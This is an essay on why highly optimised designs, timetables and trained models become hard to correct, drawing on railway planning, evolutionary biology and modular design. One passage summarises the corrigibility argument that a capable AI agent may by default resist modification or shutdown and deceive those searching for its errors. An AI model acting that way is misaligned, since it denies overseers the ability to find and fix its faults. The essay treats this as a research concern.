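# Why Optimised Solutions Resist Later Correction, and What It Costs to Keep Them Correctable

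## What it means for a solution to be correctable

A solution is correctable when people can notice its errors and fix them quickly, without much effort or expense. Engineers, technology planners and AI researchers have all found that a design, program, policy or trained model often becomes harder to change as it approaches the best performance its makers can get from it. This difficulty has several separate causes and does not arise everywhere. Where it does, makers can often regain some correctability by accepting lower performance.

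Suppose a train line has six legs, each taking at least 20 minutes. One planner wants the shortest total journey and schedules exactly 20 minutes a leg, two hours in all. Another adds five spare minutes to every leg, which makes the journey two and a half hours. Then a bridge on the second leg closes, and the detour adds 12 minutes. On the tight timetable, the train runs 12 minutes late at every later station and delays any train that waits for its passengers or needs the same stretch of single track. On the loose timetable, it finishes the second leg 7 minutes late, the third 2 minutes late, and the fourth on time.

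Each timetable is a *solution*, anything that people make or choose to meet a goal. The *objective* is the quantity they want to maximise or minimise, here total journey time. *Performance* is how well the solution meets that objective under the conditions its makers assumed. Both planners assumed an open bridge, so the tight timetable performs better even though it copes worse when that assumption fails. The tight timetable is also an *optimised solution*, one that a search or tuning process has brought close to the best performance its method allows. The five minutes are *slack*, which is capacity, time or margin beyond what is needed for current performance.

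Pätzold (2019), in *Finding Robust Periodic Timetables by Integrating Delay Management*, made the same comparison by simulation on a 250-station model of Germany's long-distance ICE network. The average scheduled journey was 166.4 minutes on a timetable made by a standard method, which allows no spare time for driving or stopping, and 185.8 minutes on one designed to withstand delays. Pätzold then simulated ten sets of everyday delays, none longer than ten minutes at source, with simulated dispatchers deciding which trains should wait for which. With delays included, the average journey took 205.9 minutes on the standard timetable and 202.1 on the robust one, and the average passenger arrived 39.5 minutes late on the standard timetable and 16.3 minutes late on the robust one. The model is crude and probably exaggerates the lateness, because it counts a missed connection as a full hour's delay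 and does not let passengers find another route. Still, under delays that Pätzold considers normal, the timetable that was 19 minutes faster on paper was slightly slower in the simulation.

### Noticing, working out, changing

Spare minutes in a timetable absorb the delay from a jammed door without anyone having to decide anything. But if a bridge stays shut for a year, somebody has to correct the timetable. They have to notice that it is wrong, work out a change that would fix it, and make that change without causing new damage. Correction can fail at any of these steps.

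Whether people notice a problem depends on what they measure. Netherlands Railways counts a train as on time if it arrives within three minutes of schedule, according to *The New Dutch Timetable*, an account by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research (the mathematics of planning). A timetable with two-minute connections could therefore strand passengers every day without hurting the punctuality statistics. Slack can even make problems harder to notice. If a track fault delays every train by four minutes, a tight timetable exposes it the same morning, whereas a loose one absorbs the delay, so nobody inspects the track.

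Working out a change can take years. *The New Dutch Timetable* (Huisman, 2009) describes how the Dutch railways replaced their timetable. The project began in June 2003, and planners generated and evaluated ten complete timetables. In March 2005 the board preferred a combination of two of them, and trains first ran to the result in December 2006. Work on the underlying mathematical model had started in the early 1990s. But a dispatcher with a train standing at a signal has only minutes, so a repair that takes a week to compute is no use. Liebchen, Lübbecke and colleagues account for this in their definition of a good plan in *The Concept of Recoverable Robustness, Linear Programming Recovery, and Railway Applications*. They require that dispatchers can repair the plan by limited means in every likely scenario, and they limit the computing power for finding a repair separately from the repair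 itself.

Then someone has to make the change. A retimed train needs a free platform, a crew still within its working hours, and carriages at the right end of the line. On a tight timetable, another train is probably using each of these, so moving one train displaces the next. On the loose timetable, a planner can add the 12-minute detour using the slack in three legs, without moving any other train. That leaves three spare minutes across those legs, so the next correction will be harder.

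*Correction cost* means the resources needed to work out and make a change once someone has noticed an error. It excludes the resources spent monitoring for errors and the harm the error does before it is fixed.

### Why a solution resists

Some solutions perform worse when altered. In a tight timetable, each departure time depends on the others around it. If a planner moves one train by three minutes and holds the rest fixed, passengers miss a connection, or two trains need the same platform at once. The change does harm because the parts fit closely with one another and with the conditions the planner assumed.

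A solution that is easy to alter in itself may also be hard to correct because other things have come to depend on it. Bus companies time their services to a train timetable, for example, and people choose where to live by the length of the commute. This growing dependence is called *entrenchment*. Netherlands Railways carried about 1.1 million passengers a day when it changed its timetable in 2006. The change drew media attention and many discussions in parliament, which INFORMS attributes to the number of daily routines that changed with it. The previous timetable structure dated from 1970 and had lasted while traffic nearly doubled, from 8.0 to 15.8 billion passenger-kilometres a year. It is hard to say how much entrenchment helped it last, because for most of that period the railway also lacked the software to build a replacement.

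Neither obstacle is deliberate, but an agent, meaning a system that chooses its actions by their expected effect on some goal, might resist correction on purpose. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) noted that programmers could simply stop and modify the AI systems of the time, but argued that a sufficiently capable agent would by default have an incentive to prevent this, since it would do less for its present goal if it were changed or inactive. A planner can estimate how much trouble a badly fitting change or angry commuters will cause and decide whether to accept it. An agent that resists may find new ways to do so as it becomes more capable, and it may undermine the first step of correction, finding errors, by deceiving the people looking for them. The remedies also differ. Spare minutes make a timetable easier to rearrange, but they do little for commuters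 who have already bought a house, and they don't affect what an agent is trying to achieve.

### Two senses of "corrigible"

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, applied the word "corrigible", meaning correctable, to decisions in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He treated corrigibility as a property to look for in technologies whose faults nobody can foresee. Soares and colleagues applied the word to AI agents in 2015, and Nayebi (2026) still uses it in their sense.

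Collingridge calls a decision highly corrigible when people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*) and the mistake does little harm that they cannot soon undo. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) explains that he called the cost of applying the remedy the "control cost", which is the same as the timetable planner's correction cost.

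The 2015 definition describes how a corrigible agent behaves. The agent at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably helps. It does not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair it or at least report the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new subsystems, which must be corrigible too.

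Being difficult to correct is different from resisting correction. A large trained model might be very expensive to retrain yet do nothing to prevent it, while a weak agent might try to block its own shutdown and be overridden by an engineer within a second. It is clearest to use "corrigible" only for agents and "correctable" for solutions in general.

### The performance–correctability frontier

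Planners could plot every possible timetable for a network on a chart, with performance on one axis and correctability on the other. For many of these timetables, there is another that does better on one measure and at least as well on the other. The timetables for which there is no such alternative form the frontier. Planners have to give up performance to gain correctability only when their timetable is on the frontier. Otherwise they can improve one without reducing the other, so the trade-off doesn't justify a poor design.

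The old Dutch timetable had ended up well inside the frontier. Its replacement put more trains on some routes over nearly the same track, and the share of trains arriving within three minutes of schedule rose from 84.8% in 2006 to a record 87.0% in 2007. Punctuality is an imperfect measure of correctability. A better sign is that, according to Huisman, the new timetable could take more traffic without major new infrastructure. Planners can use that slack for changes nobody has specified yet. However, part of the gain came from the frontier moving outwards, because planners in 1970 had no software that could have found the timetable of 2006.

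The extra journey time needed to keep a timetable correctable varies along the frontier. Pätzold also tested a timetable between the two extremes, with a scheduled journey of 177.6 minutes and an average delay of 27.0 minutes. Moving from the tightest timetable to this one adds 11.2 scheduled minutes and removes 12.5 minutes of delay. Moving from this one to the loosest adds another 8.2 and removes another 10.7. None of the three is better than another on both measures, as one would expect of points on a frontier, although they come from approximate methods and better timetables may exist. In *A Combined Simulation-Optimization Approach for Robust Timetabling on Main Railway Lines*, a simulation of the congested Swedish Western Main Line, large reductions in delay required journeys only marginally longer than those in a real timetable that planners had made by hand.

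Liebchen and colleagues consider the extreme case of a timetable that must survive every likely set of disturbances with no adjustment during operation. Each train ride then needs an absurd amount of spare time, at least equal to all the disturbance likely in the whole network. Planners need much less if dispatchers may adjust trains as they run, so the ability to make repairs can replace some of the slack. Even then, Liebchen and colleagues leave out large disturbances because they consider it unreasonable to prepare a published timetable for catastrophes. If the detour in the example added 40 minutes, the loose timetable would fail as well, because it has only 25 minutes of slack from the second leg onwards. Adding enough slack to cover that case would slow trains every day to guard against a closure that may never happen.

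### Goodhart's law

Pätzold's tightest timetable has the shortest scheduled journey and the longest actual one. Scheduled time was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what passengers care about. The economist Charles Goodhart first observed, in monetary policy, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. This observation, known as Goodhart's law, applies to almost any search for the best score.

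Part of the effect is statistical. Suppose each candidate solution has a true value V and a proxy score U = V + e, where V and the error e are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among candidates with a given score, the error then averages half that score. The top score among 10 candidates overstates that candidate's true value by about 1.1 on average, and the top score among 1,000 does so by about 2.3. In this model, the winner of the larger search is still better on average, but it falls further short of what its makers expect, and they are more likely to have to correct it later.

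Real errors in a score often do more harm than random noise. For example, total scheduled time counts every spare minute as a loss, so a search that minimises it removes spare minutes wherever it can, including those that would have absorbed a delay. Past some point, the true outcome gets worse while the score keeps improving. The search has then made a correction more likely to be necessary and removed the slack that would have made it easy.

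Soares and colleagues cite a case in which Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up signals from nearby personal computers. It met the objective as written, but would presumably have stopped working if the computers were moved.

A better objective can remove much of the harm that a hard search does, so people do not always need to optimise less. The Dutch planners searched harder than their predecessors and got a more reliable timetable, because they judged each candidate by expected profit, and their estimate of profit accounted for transfers, travel times and simulated punctuality. Even a better objective leaves some harm, because a simulation tests a timetable only against the disturbances that somebody thought to include.

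## Why most changes to a well-tuned solution make it worse

If a planner moves one train on a tight timetable and leaves the others alone, the timetable usually gets worse. Sean Herrington thinks the same is true of optimised things in general. In *Changes to an optimised thing make it worse*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in April 2026, he claims that any unplanned effects of changing an optimised thing will do harm.

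His example is a watch from an alien planet. It seems to run slow against the clock on its owner's spaceship, so the owner fits a gear of a slightly different size. The next day the watch alternates between running fast and slow. The owner traces the fluctuation to a spring, removes it, and sands down a disc that isn't quite circular. After that the watch keeps worse time than ever. The original gear followed the planet's solar year, while the new one follows its sidereal year, measured against the stars. The new gear's alloy also expands differently in the heat of the day. The spring had compensated for heat expansion, and the disc's odd shape for the planet's elliptical orbit.

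The new gear did what the owner wanted, but the owner had checked the watch against the wrong clock and had not thought about the alloy. Removing the spring and sanding the disc did further harm because the owner mistook working parts for faults.

Herrington also compares a well-tuned solution to a position at or near the top of a mountain. From the summit every step leads down, and from just below it most steps do. When there are many possible directions, a random step reliably produces a medium-sized loss, instead of sometimes a big loss and sometimes a small gain. He doesn't derive this, but the mathematics is short, and biologists have used it since 1930.

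### The odds for a random change

Suppose a solution has *n* adjustable features, such as the departure times in a timetable. Each version of the solution is a point in an *n*-dimensional space, and its performance is the height of the ground at that point. A version that outperforms all its near neighbours sits on a *peak*. If the peak is smooth and there is room to move in every direction, the ground at the top must be level, because any slope would lead somewhere higher. The loss near the top therefore grows with the square of *z*, the distance from the peak. If the peak is equally steep on all sides, performance in suitable units is 100 − *z*².

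A step of length *r* from the top therefore lowers the height by *r*², whatever its direction. In biology, the height is *fitness* (success at surviving and reproducing) and the steps are mutations. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* (2026) notes that for a population exactly at its optimum, mutations that affect every trait can only be neutral or harmful. A real population tends to settle slightly below the peak, where the gains from helpful mutations balance the losses from harmful ones that have spread by chance. Most human designs are presumably some way below their peaks too.

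Suppose the solution starts at distance *d* from the peak, and let θ be the angle between a random step of length *r* and the direction of the peak. By the law of cosines, the squared distance after the step is *d*² + *r*² − 2*dr* cos θ. Performance changes by 2*dr* cos θ − *r*², so the step helps only if cos θ is greater than *r*/(2*d*). With two features and *r* = 0.2*d*, a step helps if its direction is within 84 degrees of the peak, which is true of 47% of directions.

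In a space of many dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given line, so cos θ is nearly always close to zero. Its average is zero and its standard deviation is 1/√*n*. The chance that the step helps is about 1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

This is *Fisher's geometric model*, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930 to show why large mutations rarely help an organism. Khan explains in *Genetical Theory, chapter 2* that, for three dimensions, Fisher gave the exact chance that a step helps as ½(1 − *r*/*D*), where *r* is the length of the step and *D* is the diameter of the sphere of better positions, or 2*d* in the notation used here. A step of 0.2*d* then helps 45% of the time. With 100 features, the same step helps about 16% of the time, and with 2,500 features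 it helps less than once in a million tries.

The table takes a solution at distance 5 from the peak, with a performance of 75, and applies random steps of length 1.

| Features | Chance that the step helps | Average change in performance | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | −1 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 16% | −1 | 1.0 |
| 2,500 | under one in a million | −1 | 0.2 |

The average loss is the same in every row, but the spread shrinks until almost every step lowers performance by about 1. This is Herrington's reliable medium-sized loss. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026) has the same result in units where performance falls by half the squared distance from the optimum. A step of size *m* lowers performance by *m*²/2 on average, and the spread narrows as the number of traits grows.

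Better tuning also lowers the odds that a random change helps, because it reduces *d*. With 100 features, a random step of length 1 helps about 46% of the time from a distance of 50, 16% of the time from a distance of 5, and less than one time in a million from a distance of 1.

Very small steps always have a nearly even chance of helping, but they gain very little when they do. If someone tries random steps and keeps only those that help, the best step size in the quadratic model with many features succeeds about 27% of the time, and the average gain per try is about 0.4*d*²/*n*. At distance 5 with 100 features, that is 0.1 per try, while reaching the peak would gain 25. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (2019) reviews two later results in biology that agree with this. Kimura showed that mutations of intermediate size are the most likely to drive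 adaptation, since tiny improvements often die out by chance. Orr found that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/*n*, which he called the cost of complexity. This slowdown is smaller when each mutation affects only some of the traits.

Some experimental evidence supports the effect of tuning. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* (2020) describes six strains of bacteria that started with defects of differing severity in their protein-making machinery. Populations from three of the strains averaged 0.8, 1.7 and 2.0 new mutations specific to that machinery, while those from the other three acquired none. The fitter the founding strain, the fewer such mutations its descendants acquired, with a correlation of −0.993. That correlation rests on only six founders, and the researchers could count only mutations that had spread far enough to be observed.

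### Aimed changes and their side effects

People don't correct a timetable by moving trains at random. A step of length 1 straight towards the peak from a distance of 5 gains 9, however many features there are. The odds in the table therefore apply to a correction only to the extent that the people making it don't know which direction leads to the peak.

Software companies test whether a change helps by showing the changed product to some users and the old one to others, then comparing the results. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) reported that in such experiments at Microsoft, about a third of ideas brought a significant improvement, a third made no significant difference, and a third did significant harm, even though each idea came from a team that expected it to help. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) reports that fewer than a third of ideas improve the measure they were meant to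 improve, and that the share is lower in an optimised product such as Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

A success rate near a third is far better than chance in a product with thousands of features. The lower rate at Bing would be expected if the product is closer to a peak. Another possible reason is that the gains still available in a well-tuned product are too small for the experiment to detect, in which case some of the apparent failures were small successes.

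These experiments also held the objective fixed, but people often need a correction because the objective or the conditions have changed, which moves the peak. If the peak moves by 5 units, a solution that was exactly on the old peak now scores 75 and has plenty of room for improvement. A solution that had missed the old peak by 3 units in a random direction would do worse, scoring 66 on average, because its old error adds to the new one.

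What Herrington's claim does identify is the cost of side effects. Suppose a change moves the solution a distance *a* straight towards the new peak, and also disturbs features that were already right. Let *s* be the overall size of the disturbance, the square root of the sum of the squared side effects. Performance then changes by

2*ad* − *a*² − *s*².

Herrington says the side effects appear only as a loss, but the change as a whole still helps if the planned part gains more than the side effects lose. For example, a full correction over a distance of 5 gains 25 without side effects. If it also shifts 100 other features by 0.3 each, the side effects subtract 9 and the net gain is 16. If it shifts them by 0.6 each, the side effects subtract 36 and the solution ends up 11 points worse. With 2,500 other features, a shift of just 0.1 in each cancels the whole gain.

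Small corrections do better here if their side effects shrink in proportion. Suppose the side effects are always twice the size of the planned move, so *s* = 2*a*. A full correction of 5 units then loses 75 points, while a correction of 1 unit gains 10 − 1 − 4 = 5 points, a fifth of the 25 available. If people then measure the remaining error, including the new side effects, and aim the next correction at it, each round can remove a fifth of the remaining loss. After ten rounds, about 11% of the original loss remains. This works only if they can see the side effects. In the story, the owner of the watch checked the result of fitting the new gear but misread it, and so aimed the next repair in the wrong direction.

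In *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014) simulated a population adapting to a steadily moving optimum. In a version with two traits, the best value of one trait changes over time while the other's stays fixed. The mutations that let the population follow this change often push the second trait away from its best value. They spread anyway, because their benefit to the first trait outweighs their harm to the second.

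People can sometimes generate a new solution for the new objective instead of patching the old one, as the Dutch railway planners did. The side effects of each separate change then matter less, because the search sets all the features together.

### The price of the first sacrifice

The same mathematics that makes random changes look dangerous also implies that some deliberate changes do very little harm. If performance is 100 − *z*², a step of 0.1 from the top is certain to reduce it, but only by 0.01. Herrington's argument is about how likely a change is to do harm, not how much harm it does.

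Suppose a designer can move a distance *x* from the peak in a direction that makes the solution easier to correct. Performance is 100 − *x*², and correctability is 10*x* on whatever scale the designer uses. Moving to *x* = 0.1 gains 1 point of correctability and loses 0.01 points of performance, a ratio of 100 to 1. Moving to *x* = 1 gains 10 points and loses 1, a ratio of 10 to 1. The ratio keeps falling with distance. Moving from 4 to 5 gains 10 points and loses 9, and moving from 5 to 6 gains 10 and loses 11. If a point of correctability is worth a point of performance, the designer should stop at 5.

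This depends on performance falling on both sides of the peak. Often a solution is best only because a limit, called a *binding constraint*, prevents it from going further in the direction of improvement. Performance is still rising at that limit, so even a small step back lowers it immediately. If performance is 100 − 5*x*, then *x* = 0.1 lowers it by 0.5 and *x* = 1 lowers it by 5, so each point of performance given up gains 2 points of correctability, however small the step.

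Both cases can arise in the same timetable. Suppose a train needs at least 20 minutes for a leg. A planner who minimises scheduled time will allow exactly 20, and every spare minute added after that lengthens the schedule by a full minute. If the planner instead minimises the average journey time including delays, too few spare minutes cause missed connections and too many waste time. The best timetable lies somewhere in between, and close to it an extra minute barely changes the average. Pätzold's three timetables seem to have had less slack than that best timetable, because the average journey with delays was shorter on each looser one. Adding slack in that range improved both measures.

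Even at a smooth peak, a small sacrifice is worthwhile only if it brings some benefit. If a mechanic needs a five-centimetre gap to reach a part, a designer who leaves a one-centimetre gap has given up space without making the part any easier to replace. Small sacrifices also add up. Under the quadratic model, moving 1 unit from the peak in each of 50 features lowers the score by 50 points, as much as moving about 7 units in a single feature.

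### Sharp and flat peaks

How far a solution can move before the loss matters depends on the shape of its peak. *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes* (2023) writes fitness as

*W* = *W*max exp(−*z*² / 2ρ²),

where *z* is again the distance from the peak and ρ is the peak's width. With ρ = 1, a move of 1 unit loses 39% of the maximum. With ρ = 10, the same move loses 0.5%. Near the top both curves are quadratic, so the first sacrifice is nearly free in both cases, but on the sharp peak "nearly free" covers a much shorter distance.

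In Fisher's model, the chance that a random change makes a solution worse depends only on the size of the change, the solution's distance from the peak and the number of features. The width of the peak does not affect that chance, but a harmful change does less damage on a flat peak than on a sharp one. For someone deciding whether to risk a correction, the size of the likely loss is probably more useful to know than the chance of a loss.

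Accepting a lower peak can therefore be worthwhile. Suppose one design performs at 100 − 10*x*² and another at 98 − *x*², where *x* is how far conditions or later changes push each design from its best setting. At *x* = 0, the first design is better by 2 points. Once *x* passes about 0.47, the second is better, and at *x* = 1 it leads by 97 to 90. People who compare only the best scores will choose the first design and won't learn how sharp its peak is until they have to change something.

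Most well-tuned solutions are sensitive to some changes and barely affected by others. A thicker strap doesn't affect how well a watch keeps time, but one extra tooth on a gear ruins it. Trained neural networks also differ in how much further training they tolerate before their performance drops. A designer who knows which parts of a solution can change without much effect can make those parts adjustable, but finding them takes experiments, and a record of the best score doesn't show which they are.

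### Landscapes with many peaks

All of this assumes a single peak, but there may be many when the effect of one part depends on the state of another. Suppose two programs exchange files and together perform at 100. Giving only the first program a better file format lowers performance to 20, because the second program can't read it. Changing only the second program also lowers performance to 20, but changing both raises it to 110. An engineer who tests one change at a time rejects both and concludes that the system is already at its best.

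The biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed the *NK model* in the late 1980s to study landscapes like this. A solution has *N* parts, each with two possible states. Each part contributes an amount to performance that depends on its own state and the states of *K* other parts, and the modeller chooses these amounts at random.

When *K* = 0, the parts don't interact, so there is one peak, and people can reach it by improving the parts separately in any order. When *K* = *N* − 1, flipping one part changes every contribution, so neighbouring versions have unrelated performance. A version is a peak if it performs better than all *N* of its neighbours. Each of these *N* + 1 versions is equally likely to be the best, so the chance of that is 1/(*N* + 1). There are 2^*N* versions, so the average number of peaks is 2^*N*/(*N* + 1), or about 50,000 for 20 parts. Values of *K* in between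 give landscapes of intermediate ruggedness.

On a rugged landscape, a correction can fail even when everyone knows the objective and measures performance perfectly. After the objective changes, a series of single improvements leads to a nearby peak, which may be far below the best one available. To get any higher, people have to accept worse performance for a while or make several matching changes at once, and it is hard to learn which changes match by testing them one at a time. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings* describes a proof by Poelwijk and colleagues that a landscape can have several peaks only if some pair of changes behaves like the two file formats, each harmful alone and helpful together. The same work showed that a landscape with only one peak can also contain such a pair.

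Biologists have measured real landscapes by building every combination of a few mutations and testing each one. Weinreich and colleagues did this for five mutations that together make a bacterium resistant to an antibiotic. The five mutations could occur in 120 different orders, but resistance increases at every step in only 18 of them. Mira and colleagues measured 15 landscapes for different drugs, and 14 had more than one peak. According to *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, measured landscapes are on average substantially rugged, but less so than they would be if the interactions between mutations were random.

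These landscapes are tiny. By 2014 researchers had published fewer than 20, none with more than eight sites of mutation, because every extra site doubles the number of strains they have to build. A population that looks stuck on a peak among five mutations may have a route to higher fitness through a sixth that nobody tested. It is similarly hard to tell whether a solution with thousands of features is at a true peak or whether people have tried only the obvious changes.

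Many changes may also have almost no effect. Hinkley and colleagues used about 70,000 samples of HIV to estimate the virus's fitness landscape across 200 genetic sites, under 15 drugs. Kouyos and colleagues found that this landscape was very rugged but also contained large networks of versions of the virus with nearly equal fitness. Where a solution is part of such a network, people can change it a long way in small steps without losing much performance, and may reach a point where a correction that used to do harm now helps.

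## How tuning for performance ties parts together and uses up slack

A change to a well-tuned solution does more harm when it disturbs many features that were already right, and how many it disturbs depends on how the makers put the solution together. To make something lighter, faster or cheaper, they can use one part for several functions, cut the margins between parts, or rely on an incidental feature of the environment. Each of these can improve performance, but it also makes a change in one place more likely to cause problems in another.

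### One part with several jobs

A conventional motorcycle has a steel frame separate from the engine and gearbox. On some high-performance models, the cast aluminium casing around the engine and gearbox is stiff enough to hold the motorcycle together, so the designers leave out the frame to save weight. Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, calls this *function sharing*. But an engineer who later wants a different casing also has to redesign the structure of the whole machine.

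Ulrich calls a product *modular* if each component does one job and people can make useful changes to it without changing its neighbours. A product is *integral* if its components share jobs, or if a change to one forces changes to others.

He compares two trailers. The modular one has a box to keep off the weather, a bed to carry the load, a hitch, springs, wheels and a fairing to reduce drag. The body of the integral one is a shell in two halves, slotted so that the strips between the slots act as springs. Suppose customers want a choice of two hitches, three load ratings, three suspensions and three kinds of weather protection, with or without the reduced drag. That makes 108 different trailers. The manufacturer can assemble all of them from 12 types of component if the trailer is modular, but needs 73 if it is integral. An engineer can raise the load rating of the modular trailer by changing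 the bed, whereas the same change to the integral trailer requires a new upper half, lower half and nosepiece.

Designers accept this because some kinds of performance depend on the whole product. Every component adds to a trailer's mass, and a component that does two jobs can weigh less than two components that do one each. Ulrich argues that designers can optimise mass, size, drag and noise only with an integral design. For qualities that depend on one component, such as the brightness of a tail light, a modular design may do better, because specialist suppliers have refined standard parts over many years. He supports the argument with examples but doesn't measure how much performance modular products lose.

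Most products mix modular and integral design. The frameless motorcycle can still have a modular ignition system, because using separate parts there reduces performance only slightly. A tyre is highly integral inside, but a driver can replace it without touching the rest of the car. Ulrich also thinks that the project management effort saved by a modular design usually far outweighs the lost performance, and gives software as an example.

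### Cutting margins

The wheel, suspension, mudguard and brakes of a modern car fit so closely together that the wheel barely has room to move. This saves space and helps to reduce drag. But the wheel cover affects how the brake cools, so even a small change to the cover can force engineers to redesign much of the brake disc, according to Ulrich.

Spare capacity protects against this kind of chain reaction. Suppose the parts of a machine draw 95 watts. If it has a 150-watt power supply, an engineer can fit a motor that draws 20 watts more without changing anything else. If it has a 100-watt supply, the new motor needs a larger supply, which gives off more heat and needs a bigger fan, which may not fit in the case. Firms sometimes pay more per unit for a standard power supply that is slightly more powerful than they need, because having fewer kinds of part simplifies purchasing and repairs.

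Cutting margins only where they seem least useful doesn't avoid the problem. In 1999, Carlson and Doyle introduced the term *highly optimised tolerance* for systems that withstand the disturbances they were designed for but, according to *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, are hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated changes. Their standard example is a forest divided by firebreaks. Suppose the eastern and western halves cover 100 hectares each, the owner can divide the forest into only 20 plots, and each fire burns only the plot where it starts. If 90% of fires start in the east, the best layout has 15 plots there and 5 in the west, and loses an average of 8 hectares per fire. An even layout loses 10. If 90% of fires later start in the west instead, the tuned layout loses nearly 19 hectares per fire, while the even one still loses 10. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, a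 mathematical analysis of the forest model, finds that a design that avoids total ruin is more robust than the fully optimised one, even if the optimisation is free of errors.

### Simon's two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) tells a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. An interruption destroys only the group he is working on.

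Let *p* be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds any one part, and let *S*ₙ be the average number of steps it takes to finish an assembly of *n* parts, counting repeated work. To add the last part, the watchmaker first has to assemble the other *n* − 1, and the final step then succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If it fails, all the work starts again. So

*S*ₙ = (*S*ₙ₋₁ + 1) / (1 − *p*),

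and, starting from *S*₀ = 0, this gives

*S*ₙ = ((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1) / *p*.

If *p* is 1%, Tempus takes about 2.3 million steps to complete an assembly of 1,000 parts. An assembly of ten parts takes 10.57 steps. Hora has to complete 111 of these smaller assemblies (100 small groups, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), which takes 1,174 steps in total.

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Tempus ÷ Hora |
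|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | about 2,000 |

Simon estimated the last ratio at about 4,000. *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996), a set of MIT teaching notes, gives the correct calculation and explains Simon's error. He multiplied the number of attempts by the work lost per interruption, which is about five steps for Hora. But nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and take the full ten steps, so Simon underestimated Hora's work by about half.

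Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. If nobody calls, Hora is 11% slower, because he has to join the groups as well as the parts. Tempus remains faster as long as interruptions are rarer than about one in 4,800 parts. Simon meant the story to illuminate biological evolution, but he warned against taking his number seriously as a guide to it.

The story is about assembly, but a correction usually starts with a finished watch. Suppose a watch has one faulty part, and opening any group makes its ten pieces come loose. To reach the part, Hora opens the watch, then one larger group, then one small group, and has 30 pieces to put back, while Tempus has 1,000. Stable groups therefore limit how much finished work a repair undoes, just as they limit how much an interruption destroys.

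Dividing parts into groups doesn't guarantee that a repair to one group leaves the others correct. If Hora fits a gear with a different number of teeth, the watch may go back together in 30 steps and still tell the wrong time, because the gears in other groups match the old one. A correction stays small only if few of its effects cross the boundaries between groups. Saltzer points out that the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible but wrong ones, and that a hierarchy may need more components or rule out a function that people want.

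### Where to draw the boundaries

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) proposed a way to divide software into modules. It compared two designs for an indexing program that takes lines of text, makes rotated copies of each line so that every word comes first once, and sorts the copies alphabetically.

The conventional design follows the order of the work. One module reads the text, another makes the rotated copies, another sorts them and another prints the result. All the modules work directly on the stored text, so each one depends on how the characters are packed in memory. If a programmer packs them differently, every module has to change.

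Parnas started instead from a list of decisions that were difficult or likely to change, and designed each module to hide one of them from the rest. One module stores the text, and other modules get a character by calling it with the character's position. If a programmer changes how the characters are packed, only the storage module has to change.

Both programs do the same job and are modular in the ordinary sense, so dividing a program into small pieces does not by itself make it easy to correct. The pieces have to match the corrections that people will want to make. Parnas's method therefore depends on predicting what is likely to change, and a change that nobody predicted may still affect every module. A boundary that nobody uses to make a change takes resources and brings no benefit, which is why economists value modules as options.

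### Circuits evolved for one goal and for several

Ulrich's designers and Parnas's programmers can keep parts separate because they expect changes. A search that scores only present performance doesn't reward keeping parts separate. In computer simulations of evolution, according to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better. Even a population that starts with a modular solution quickly loses it, because there are so many ways to connect one module to another that one of them almost always improves the score.

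Real organisms are much more modular. For example, as *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post, notes, some parts of proteins keep their function when biologists fuse them to other proteins. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon suggested in 2005 that changing goals could explain the difference. They evolved simulated circuits made of NAND gates, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. One goal was to compute

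(*x* XOR *y*) AND (*z* XOR *w*),

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is 1. When the goal stayed fixed, the circuits came out non-modular. In other runs, Kashtan and Alon changed the AND in the middle to an OR, and back again, every 20 generations. These circuits developed separate blocks for the two XORs and another block to combine them. After each switch, the population adapted within a few generations, since only the combining block had to change.

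*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* describes a similar experiment with the fixed goal (*x* EQ *y*) AND (*w* EQ *z*), where EQ means that the two inputs match. Four populations of 1,000 circuits each evolved side by side, with a tenth of each population moving to neighbouring ones every generation. They reached the highest possible score after a few thousand generations. A typical circuit was non-modular and had 11 gates, the fewest that can compute the goal. Building each piece separately takes five NAND gates for each EQ and two for the AND, or 12 in total. Keeping the parts separate would therefore add only one gate here, but a search that penalises extra gates removes it.

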